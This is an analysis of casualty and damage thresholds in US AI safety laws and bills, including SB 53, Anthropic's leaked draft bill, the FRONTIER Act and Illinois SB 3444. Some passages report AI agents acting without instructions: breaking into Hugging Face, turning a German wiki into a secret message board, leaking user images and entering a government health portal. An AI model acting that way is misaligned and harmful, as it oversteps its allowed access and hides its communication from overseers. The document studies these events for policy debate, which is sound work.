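Aum Shinrikyo was such a group, and it is the best evidence for the other side. It had money, trained scientists and, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie note, an interest in biological weapons as a means of human extinction. Its two best-known sarin attacks killed 22 people in total, and its biological attempts killed nobody. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents*, a review of the medical literature, concludes that terrorists' many attempts to use chemical agents have had "limited success to date". Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a report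 on 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

Anyone who predicts thousands of deaths from the next attack should explain why earlier attacks killed far fewer. Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997), in *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, estimated that an anthrax attack on a suburb could cost $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. The 2001 anthrax attack killed five people. It was much smaller than the attack they had modelled, so it didn't disprove their estimate, but a planner who had read only the model would have been badly misled about what was likely. The paper also found that rapid preventive treatment would do the most to reduce losses, and in 2001 health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics.

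The record therefore bears more on whether a risk is material than on whether it is foreseeable, because it makes a large toll seem less likely but not hard to imagine. How much less likely depends on why past tolls were low. If attackers mostly lacked skill, a model that gives expert-level help removes that obstacle, and the record is a poor guide to attacks that use one. The record remains a fairly good guide if prompt medical care, police work or the attackers' limited aims did more to limit deaths.

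Even if few past attacks killed more than 50 people, the risk of one that does can still be large by other standards. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model will contribute to a chemical attack at one in ten a year, and estimates from past attacks that one in a hundred kills more than 50 people. The chance that the model contributes to an attack that deadly is then one in 1,000 a year, five times the limit that HSE proposed for an industrial site.

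## Do the thresholds leave mass-casualty dangers unregulated, as safety advocates say?

The thresholds leave some mass-casualty dangers unregulated, but fewer than critics of the "50 deaths" figure suggest. A developer that guards against a chemical attack with 500 victims will usually guard against one with 30 victims too. Most of the mass-casualty dangers that SB 53 omits fall outside the pathways it lists, so lowering the figure would not cover them. The figures matter more in a law that decides when the government may stop a model. In October 2026, a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started a public dispute about such a law.

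### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. The draft put into legal language a framework that the company had published in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes that framework.

The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only for a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's list also includes chemical,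 radiological and nuclear weapons. Journalists may have shortened the draft's list, since they also describe its language as matching California's. If the draft does leave out chemical weapons, no court could block a model for helping people make nerve agents, however many people those might kill.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer's models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to make its own case to a federal judge in Washington. No other federal body could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

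The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) reports these details in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, an analysis for the news site Transformer. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

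### What the critics objected to

Complaints about the number were the easiest to understand. TechSpot joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently wasn't a problem. One headline reduced the draft to "50 free kills". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics said the draft let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the draft "a bad joke", but his objection was to AI companies writing their own laws at all.

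The specialists who attacked the draft mostly had other complaints, and a lower figure would answer none of them.

One objection was about the court process. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would tell the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Most judges would consider the second harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case, but only the developer's lawyers would have an explicit instruction in the statute to cite.

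The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the government can already do this in practice, though in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He is referring to a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic earlier in 2026, which placed its Fable 5 and Mythos models under export restrictions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found it troubling that the public knew so few of the facts. Hashim thinks this kind of treatment explains Anthropic's draft bill, which he sees as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government.

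A judge would probably get involved under either approach. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks of restricting AI models, predicts that developers will challenge such restrictions under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. In practice, the approaches differ in whether people can keep using the model while the judge decides.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticised the draft because it sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. He expects this to make them compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Weak audits would affect the thresholds too, because an evaluator's report may be the Commerce Department's only way to learn that a model could exceed them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier, stricter House draft required auditors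 to report to a federal AI office twice a year and to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors.

Complaints about overriding state law were familiar by October. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that House draft the best federal framework so far but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Anthropic's draft went further in one respect, because it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that Congress should at least replace state laws with a system that can change over time. Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

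The word "imminent" may exclude more dangers than the figures do. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model will probably help somebody release a pathogen within the next three years and that thousands will die. The toll is far above 50 and the risk is foreseeable, but a judge could easily find that it isn't imminent. Cutting the threshold to five casualties would make no difference. Anthropic's draft shares this requirement with the FRONTIER Act, which lets the government suspend a model only if the risk is imminent.

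### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within three days. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, and the first reports of a revision were about that wording. He defended the thresholds more briefly. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that they came directly from California law and did not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. Cimino added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" but suggested no new figure.

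California's SB 53 is weak support for the figures because no one who wrote it has publicly explained them. Anthropic gave technical help on the bill, so when it cited the law, it was partly citing its own work.

In early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a long post about the affair, reproduced in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said he had not read the draft before it leaked, admitted that it overrode too much state law, and said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. He was unsure whether Anthropic would write new legislative text. The post doesn't mention the casualty or damage figures, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised draft or a different threshold.

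Amodei defended the court process, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax about what it approves because nobody makes it work carefully, while one that has to justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is plausible for a licensing system, in which an agency has to approve every model before release. It is less convincing for Anthropic's draft, under which a model would stay on the market unless the government won its case, so making cases harder to win would probably mean fewer models blocked.

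Cimino compared the process to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical risks. The comparison is fair on speed, but it weakens the case for the thresholds. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the government can ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger that could reasonably be expected to cause "death or serious physical harm", and a danger to one worker is enough. The Toxic Substances Control Act has a similar procedure for chemicals that pose an imminent and unreasonable risk of "serious or widespread injury", also without a minimum number of people harmed. Anthropic could reply that closing a trench or a factory line costs much less than withdrawing a model that millions of people use. That would be a reason to set the figure above one, but it doesn't explain why it should be 50.

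Amodei (2026) uses looser language in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". Something could look wrong to a company long before anyone could prove an imminent risk to more than 50 people.

### Testing the argument for lower figures

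The argument that the thresholds are too high needs four premises:

1. Frontier models can foreseeably contribute to harm below both thresholds.
2. A law with these thresholds does nothing about such harm.
3. Other laws do not deal with it adequately.
4. Lower figures would bring it within the law.

Models can contribute to harm on this scale. Attacks such as the 2001 anthrax letters and the Salisbury poisoning killed or seriously injured far fewer than 51 people. AI agents have also begun to do smaller kinds of damage on their own. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broke into an Australian government health portal.

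A law with these thresholds still does something about some smaller harms. SB 53 makes a developer plan for capabilities that could hurt more than 50 people, and most of the precautions work whatever the size of the attack. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, the model will refuse a man who would have killed 12 people as well as one who would have killed 500. The exception is harm with a natural limit, such as a poison that is only practical for one household's food or a theft of $30 million, which a developer can leave out of its plan.

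The advocates' claim is closer to the truth for a law like Anthropic's draft. Under such a law, a judge could not block a model that was likely to help kill 30 people, however strong the evidence.

Most attacks kill fewer than 50 people, but the rarer, deadlier ones probably account for most expected deaths. If attacks follow the pattern that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism, those that kill 50 people or fewer account for only about 6 percent of expected deaths if the worst possible attack kills 10,000 people, and about 19 percent if the worst kills 1,000. The pattern probably exaggerates how common very deadly attacks are, so the smaller attacks' true share could be higher.

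### What other laws cover

Negligence law has no minimum number of victims. The family of one person who died can sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care, which gives developers a reason to be careful. Liability works best when the company can afford the damages. At the federal value of $14.2 million per life, a large developer could pay for 12 deaths (about $170 million), but no company could pay for a million ($14 trillion). The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers too little incentive to prevent harm on that scale.

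That is a good reason to have special rules for very large harms and leave smaller ones to the courts, but it only modestly supports a threshold of 50 deaths. At the federal value per death, 50 deaths come to $710 million. That is more than a year's revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, but the richest AI companies could pay many times that amount. Actual awards also vary widely and can be much higher than the federal value.

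Lawsuits come after the harm, and victims have to prove that the model contributed to it. If a criminal used the model, the developer will argue that the criminal alone was responsible. Negligence law therefore handles an accidental crash better than a deliberate poisoning, and it works worst when nobody traces the harm to a model.

Criminal law deals with people who use a model to attack others. It is much less useful when AI agents break into a company without anyone's instructions, because computer-crime laws generally require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the developer had that state of mind, and often no one did.

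Product rules cover some uses of AI. Regulators can order recalls of cars and medical devices, including their software. But no federal agency has a general power to recall a chatbot, and the government's use of export restrictions against Anthropic suggests that it lacked a more suitable tool.

| Danger | What applies before anyone is hurt | What applies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a poisoner attack 30 people | SB 53, if the same help could foreseeably hurt more than 50 | Murder and assault laws for the poisoner; possible negligence claims against the developer |
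| Agents break into other companies' computers without instructions | SB 53, if such attacks could foreseeably cross a threshold | Civil claims by the companies; perhaps nobody to prosecute |
| A medical app built on a general-purpose model recommends a fatal dose | Federal device rules, if the app counts as a medical device | Negligence and product claims |
| A model helps design a truck bomb that kills 200 people | Nothing in SB 53 | Murder laws for the bomber; possible negligence claims against the developer |
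| A hacker directs a model step by step through an attack that blacks out a city | Nothing in SB 53 | Computer-crime laws for the hacker; possible negligence claims against the developer |

The truck bomb and the blackout are the clearest mass-casualty dangers in the table, and SB 53 excludes both because neither fits the pathways it covers. Lowering the casualty figure would not change that, but it would help cover the poisoner if the poison could not foreseeably hurt more than 50 people.

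Mowshowitz thinks the complaints about high thresholds are valid, and he cites the Hugging Face break-in to strengthen the case for change. The break-in shows that agents can do things that worry almost everyone without coming near 50 casualties. But as far as is known it injured no one, so even a threshold of one casualty would not have covered it. It is an argument for rules that apply to dangerous behaviour whether or not anyone is hurt, like SB 53's duty to report certain deception by a model.

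Lawmakers can also expand the kinds of harm the law covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the American bills with European Union rules, which also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The EU can apply its rules to smaller models that it considers a systemic risk. A broader list of harms would address the dangers in the table better than lowering the death threshold from 50 to 10, but it would also revive the industry's complaint that developers can't tell what the law covers.

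### Does a threshold permit the deaths beneath it?

Conduct that falls below the threshold for one legal duty or power can still be illegal. In California, stealing goods worth more than $950 can be a felony, but stealing $900 worth is still a crime. SB 53 similarly adds duties for dangers above its thresholds and leaves existing law in place below them. An attack that kills 40 people is still murder, and the victims' families can sue the developer just as they could before the law took effect.

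The joke about 49 deaths also leaves out the injured. An attack that killed 49 people would almost certainly seriously injure at least two more. In any case, a judge would have to assess the danger in advance, when nobody could tell a risk to 49 people from a risk to 51.

The charge is fair if a law also removes protection against dangers below its threshold. One test is to compare what officials could do before and after the law about a smaller danger, such as a model that will probably help kill 30 people. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not ask a judge to block that model and no other federal agency could suspend it, which would close off the most direct way of preventing the deaths. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and national security powers in place, but those powers may not fit the case.

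The effect on the states is less clear. If the draft's ban on states suspending models covered only "catastrophic-risk grounds", a literal reading would let a state court suspend a model over a risk to 30 people but not over a risk to 60. Developers would presumably argue that the ban covered both. Cimino said that ambiguities would favour the states, that state liability law would survive, and that Anthropic would clarify the states' role. If Congress instead followed Amodei's later position and made federal rules a minimum, a state could set a lower threshold, and the federal figure would matter much less.

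A threshold can also affect how much harm people consider acceptable without changing anyone's legal rights. In most negligence cases, obeying a statute does not prove that a company took reasonable care, but a jury may consider it. A developer could tell the jury that it followed SB 53 and that the legislature chose to focus on larger attacks.

In Britain, a chemical plant that meets the Health and Safety Executive's limit for accidents with 50 deaths must still reduce its risks as far as is reasonably practicable. SB 53 has no such duty for harm below its thresholds. Adding one would address safety advocates' objection better than lowering the death threshold to ten, because critics could then object that the law permits ten deaths.

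## Should the threshold depend on what it triggers?

The threshold should depend on what it triggers. A duty to write a plan burdens a company far less than an order to withdraw a product, so it is justified for smaller harms. But a more severe measure doesn't always need a higher threshold. A rule that applies only when harm is likely can reasonably have a lower threshold than one that also covers remote risks. And if a law protects companies from lawsuits over harms above the threshold, lowering it protects them more.

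### The same figures in different laws

| Law or bill | What follows when a risk or harm meets the threshold | Casualty threshold | Damage threshold | Effect of a lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE Act, as amended | A large developer must plan for the risk and publish its plan | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Companies plan for more dangers |
| SB 53, whistleblower chapter | Certain employees may report the danger without retaliation | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Employees can safely report more dangers |
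| RAISE Act, first version | A developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | The ban covers more models |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A developer must take reasonable care or face penalties | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Companies must guard against more dangers |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the model if the risk is imminent | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The Secretary can suspend more models |
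| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | A developer does not have to pay for the harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Companies escape liability more often |

Duties can differ even where the definition is the same. In SB 315, Illinois copied California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026), while California gives them 15 days.

The figures mattered less in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act than they appear to in the table, because a test of "reasonable" care or "unreasonable" risk lets a court consider how likely the harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent. SB 53's whistleblower chapter leaves less room for such judgement. It protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger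 to the public.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the threshold is too demanding for whistleblowers, because an engineer can seldom calculate how much harm a new kind of risk would do. The law's wording also suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report. New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

A court would probably protect an engineer who feared 49 deaths, because serious injuries count too. But until a court has ruled, the engineer has to decide whether to speak without knowing that, and LawAI expects the uncertainty to keep some people quiet. There is little to gain from their silence, since a mistaken report to the attorney general mostly takes up some of an official's time. The case for a high threshold is therefore weaker for these protections than anywhere else in SB 53.

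The figure matters when an employee reports a danger that is legal, but not when the employee reports that the company has broken the law, for example by ignoring its own plan. The FRONTIER Act would give whistleblowers no reporting route at all, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

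### How the government could suspend a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or means of access. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary could issue a short provisional order, then a longer final one if necessary.

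The Secretary can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. After receiving the order, the company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. The order expires within 45 days.

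At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but in the federal rules for suspending government contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than "more likely than not."

A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts, and must lift it once the risk has passed. A company that disobeys could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violate an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

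Judges would have a limited role. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a company could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. A judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the government would have had to persuade a judge before blocking a model.

Section 8 would still give companies more protection than Anthropic had when the Commerce Department put its Fable 5 model under export controls in June 2026. Bullock writes that the order barred only foreign nationals but in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and that the company got no due process.

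Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, officials could still use other powers against smaller risks. If they feared 30 deaths, they could use export controls where those applied, but if they feared 300, they would have to use section 8. Lowering the casualty threshold would therefore extend the Secretary's power and limit other officials' powers.

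The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires only the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending. A model that will probably help someone release a pathogen within three years arguably poses a present risk. A judge might instead give "imminent" its usual meaning and require the harm to be close. It is therefore unclear whether the Secretary could suspend a model over a 1 percent chance of disaster.

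### A bill that would have shielded developers

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which used a similar threshold for the opposite purpose. It would have protected frontier model developers from liability for very large harms. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative.

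The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in property. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol until it released the model.

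Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped a terrorist make a nerve agent. If the attack killed 99 people and injured nobody else, their families could sue for negligence. At the federal value per death, their losses would come to about $1.4 billion. If one more person died, the liability shield would apply and the developer would owe nothing. The developer's lawyers would therefore have a reason to argue for the higher toll, and the victims' lawyers for the lower one. If legislators had lowered the threshold from 100 to 50, as California's did in SB 53, they would have extended the shield to attacks with 50 to 99 casualties.

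Other parts of the definition were also broader than SB 53's, and in this bill a broader definition gave companies more protection. The definition counted unsupervised conduct that would be a crime of negligence if a human did it, so a deadly mistake could qualify. It also didn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, so a developer could argue that 100 separate deaths added up to one critical harm.

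Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objected that companies would get almost complete protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

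OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. A better argument for some limit on liability is that damages beyond what a company can pay add little deterrence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this among the reasons liability alone may not make companies careful enough.

That argument doesn't support a shield that starts at 100 casualties, because the richest AI companies could pay the damages for 100 deaths. Trout instead wants lawmakers to require developers to insure against catastrophic risks. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does something similar for nuclear power in the United States. It limits what reactor operators owe after an accident, but it also requires them to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool that compensates victims. SB 3444 would have limited liability without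 providing another source of compensation.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. It said it had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, according to a Transformer report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the audit bill that became law (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without passing it (BillTrack50, 2026).

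The FRONTIER Act contains a narrower shield of the same kind. It would license independent evaluators to assess the largest developers. Nobody could sue an evaluator over harm from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. If an evaluator negligently approved a model that then contributed to 40 deaths, the victims' families could try to sue the evaluator, but they could not if the model contributed to 60.

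### Weighing the cost of a duty against the harm

A simple model shows how the right figure depends on what the law does. Suppose that complying with a duty costs C, that a harm of size H has probability p, and that the duty removes a share r of the risk. On average, the duty prevents p × r × H of harm, so it is worth imposing when

H > C / (p × r).

This resembles the negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. The test compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm.

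The costs, probabilities and shares in this table are invented. The last column converts the results into deaths at the federal value.

| Duty or power | Cost | Probability of harm | Share of risk removed | Harm needed to justify it | Equivalent in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting an employee report a danger | $100,000 | 1% | 10% | $100 million | About 7 |
| Making a company disclose its plan | $1 million | 1% | 10% | $1 billion | About 70 |
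| Blocking one dangerous use of a model | $5 million | 1% | 50% | $1 billion | About 70 |
| Suspending a model over an unlikely harm | $100 million | 1% | 90% | $11 billion | About 780 |
| Suspending a model over a likely harm | $100 million | 50% | 90% | $220 million | About 16 |

The model's threshold for the disclosure duty matches the law's $1 billion only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If disclosure cost $5 million, the threshold would be $5 billion. The model is more useful for comparing duties. At the same probability, the harm must be about 11 times as large to justify a full suspension as to justify disclosure, while an order that blocks one dangerous use requires no larger a harm than disclosure does. The Secretary's power to issue narrow orders therefore makes a low threshold easier to defend.

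The cost of a real suspension would vary greatly. A developer that barely counts as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act has had $5 billion in revenue over three years. If a 45-day order stopped all of its sales, it would lose about $205 million, and a company with ten times the revenue would lose about $2 billion. Lost revenue is only a rough guide to the cost to society, since some customers would switch to another model and others might lose much more than they pay.

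### What a requirement of imminence changes

The last two rows of the table describe the same suspension, but the harm needed to justify it falls from $11 billion to $220 million because the probability rises from 1 to 50 percent. If "imminent" means likely as well as near, the rule already excludes unlikely harms, and lawmakers have less reason to also require an enormous toll. With these invented numbers, a suspension to prevent $1 billion of harm is worthwhile if the probability is above about 11 percent.

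If "imminent" means only that the risk exists now, a $1 billion threshold looks too low. The Secretary could then impose a suspension costing $100 million over a 1 percent chance of $1 billion in damage, even though the suspension would prevent only $9 million of harm on average.

The casualty threshold is harder to defend as a trigger for a full suspension, because 51 serious injuries are enough to meet it, and the harm from them is only about $76 million at federal values. On cost alone, a $100 million suspension would not be worthwhile even if those injuries were certain to happen without it.

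A rule with separate minimums for size and likelihood can also exclude cases where suspension makes sense. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of helping to kill 30 people. Suspending it would prevent about $192 million of harm on average, nearly twice the cost of the suspension, but 30 deaths alone do not meet the casualty threshold. Now suppose another model has a 1 percent chance of helping to kill 10,000 people. Suspending it would prevent about $1.3 billion of harm on average, but a judge could find that the harm is not imminent.

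Lawmakers could cover both cases with a sliding scale that sets a higher threshold for less likely harms. With the invented costs above, the threshold would range from about 16 deaths at a 50 percent probability to about 780 at 1 percent. Officials would have to estimate probabilities, which they may do badly, but a judge deciding whether harm is imminent has to make a similar estimate, if only implicitly.

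### What the model leaves out

The probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation. If two careful companies' estimates of the yearly chance of an attack differ by a factor of 100, their answers will too. The share of risk removed is just as uncertain, because suspending one AI model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from a rival's.

The model also treats every loss as a sum of money that is in principle recoverable. A mistaken 45-day suspension does damage but eventually ends, while some of the disasters that worry safety advocates would be irreversible. The model also leaves out whether the victims accepted the risk and whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. These omissions mostly make it understate the case for acting against very large harms.

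Other omissions could favour either side. A company might take more care because it knows the government can suspend its model, so the power could be useful even if nobody used it. But an official might use the power to punish a company for political reasons. Disclosure can have value beyond the harm it directly prevents, because reports help regulators learn which risks are real, even when an incident hurt nobody.

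The formula should also use the probability that remains after a company has taken the precautions it would take anyway. Trout begins with an idealised case in which fully informed companies that face full liability already choose the efficient level of care, so a further duty would only add cost. Real companies may take less care because they are racing competitors, expect a government rescue or are too confident in their own products.

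### Using expected harm instead of severity

SB 53's figures measure only severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies on expected harm, at least for misuse of models in cyberattacks and biological attacks.

For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the average harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 percent, the total becomes $60 million, so the model adds $40 million.

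Anterola and colleagues also adjust the result for how people access the model. Releasing its weights publicly would increase the harm, while checking customers' identities and monitoring their use would reduce it.

One estimate is that public access to a model with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. Many of the inputs are assumptions made for the estimate, which doesn't subtract the harm that AI could prevent by helping defenders.

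About $50 billion of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and simple malware. Hardly any of these would count under SB 53, because each incident is far below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing a yearly total with a single-incident figure. If lawmakers wrote a yearly total into SB 53, the law would cover the everyday phishing that worried the California Chamber of Commerce in 2024.

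Using expected harm could also weaken the law. If lawmakers set the threshold at 50 expected deaths, a developer could leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths out of its plan, because that is only 10 expected deaths. Lawmakers would need a much lower figure, and no existing law suggests what it should be.

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues could not produce an estimate. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody knows how often an attempt would succeed, and they found no standard test that covers every step from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. This makes expected harm hardest to calculate for one of the dangers that most concerned the drafters of SB 53.

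Even for cyberattacks, they would tie extra safeguards to a model's abilities rather than to a sum of money. The safeguards would apply once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while no model released before 2026 had succeeded. Auditors can repeat such a test, but they can't repeat a guess about next year's losses. Expected harm would mainly help decide which abilities to test for.

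The FRONTIER Act already includes a similar calculation. Licensed evaluators would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. ARI objects that the developer would still make the initial decision to release a model, and has a strong incentive to decide in its own favour. The Secretary could issue an emergency order without making this comparison, although the harm done by withdrawing a useful model is one of the main reasons for caution.

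### The case for one figure

A uniform figure gives companies one definition to apply. Jarrett Catlin of the trade group TechNet told the Illinois Senate that smaller companies have trouble keeping up with a patchwork of state laws, Cutinello reports. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that contradictory state rules could force companies to build separate products for different states.

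These are good reasons for every state to have the same rules, but they don't show that different duties need the same figure. Congress could set one national figure for planning and another for suspension. King praises the FRONTIER Act for giving the largest developers the heaviest duties, and lawmakers could similarly match duties to the size of the harm.

A better argument for one figure is that estimates of harm are too rough to support several. If a developer can't tell a risk of 50 deaths from a risk of 500, separate thresholds may add legal work without changing many decisions. The argument is stronger for an engineered disease, whose possible toll would exceed any of the thresholds. It is weaker for a theft or a cyberattack, where a company may be able to limit how much a model can reach. It is also weaker for suspension orders, because the difference between $1 billion and $11 billion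 can determine whether an order does more good than harm.

A single definition also ties together rules that lawmakers may want to change separately. In the FRONTIER Act, it affects what companies plan for, when the Secretary can suspend a model, when victims can sue an evaluator and which state rules the bill overrides. If Congress cut the casualty figure to ten so that companies would plan for smaller attacks, it would also protect evaluators from more lawsuits and block more state rules. If a judge read the definition narrowly to keep a popular model on the market, developers could cite that reading to justify leaving dangers out of their plans.

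Separate thresholds would not have to double a company's work. If Congress kept 50 casualties as the threshold for planning and set a higher one for suspending a model over an unlikely harm, the company's plan would already cover every risk above the higher threshold.

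## Can a low threshold help prevent much larger catastrophes?

A low threshold can help, mainly because it makes companies plan for capabilities whose worst effects go far beyond 50 casualties. It is less useful for early warning, because many of the best warnings come from events that injure nobody. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The break-in injured no one, and a California official said OpenAI did not have to report it under SB 53.

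### How much larger other definitions are

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar for severe harm than California does. Its "thousands" of casualties means at least 2,000, which is 40 times California's casualty threshold, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times California's damage threshold. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but was still using it on September 1, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

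Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, gave figures similar to OpenAI's as examples of a catastrophe. In August 2025, xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, close to the figures in earlier drafts of SB 53. Many developers are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written policies of twelve companies. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

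Researchers who study global catastrophes use much higher figures. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would. They set no exact threshold between those figures. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) set theirs at the death of about a tenth of the world's population. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so its definition doesn't require a particular number of deaths.

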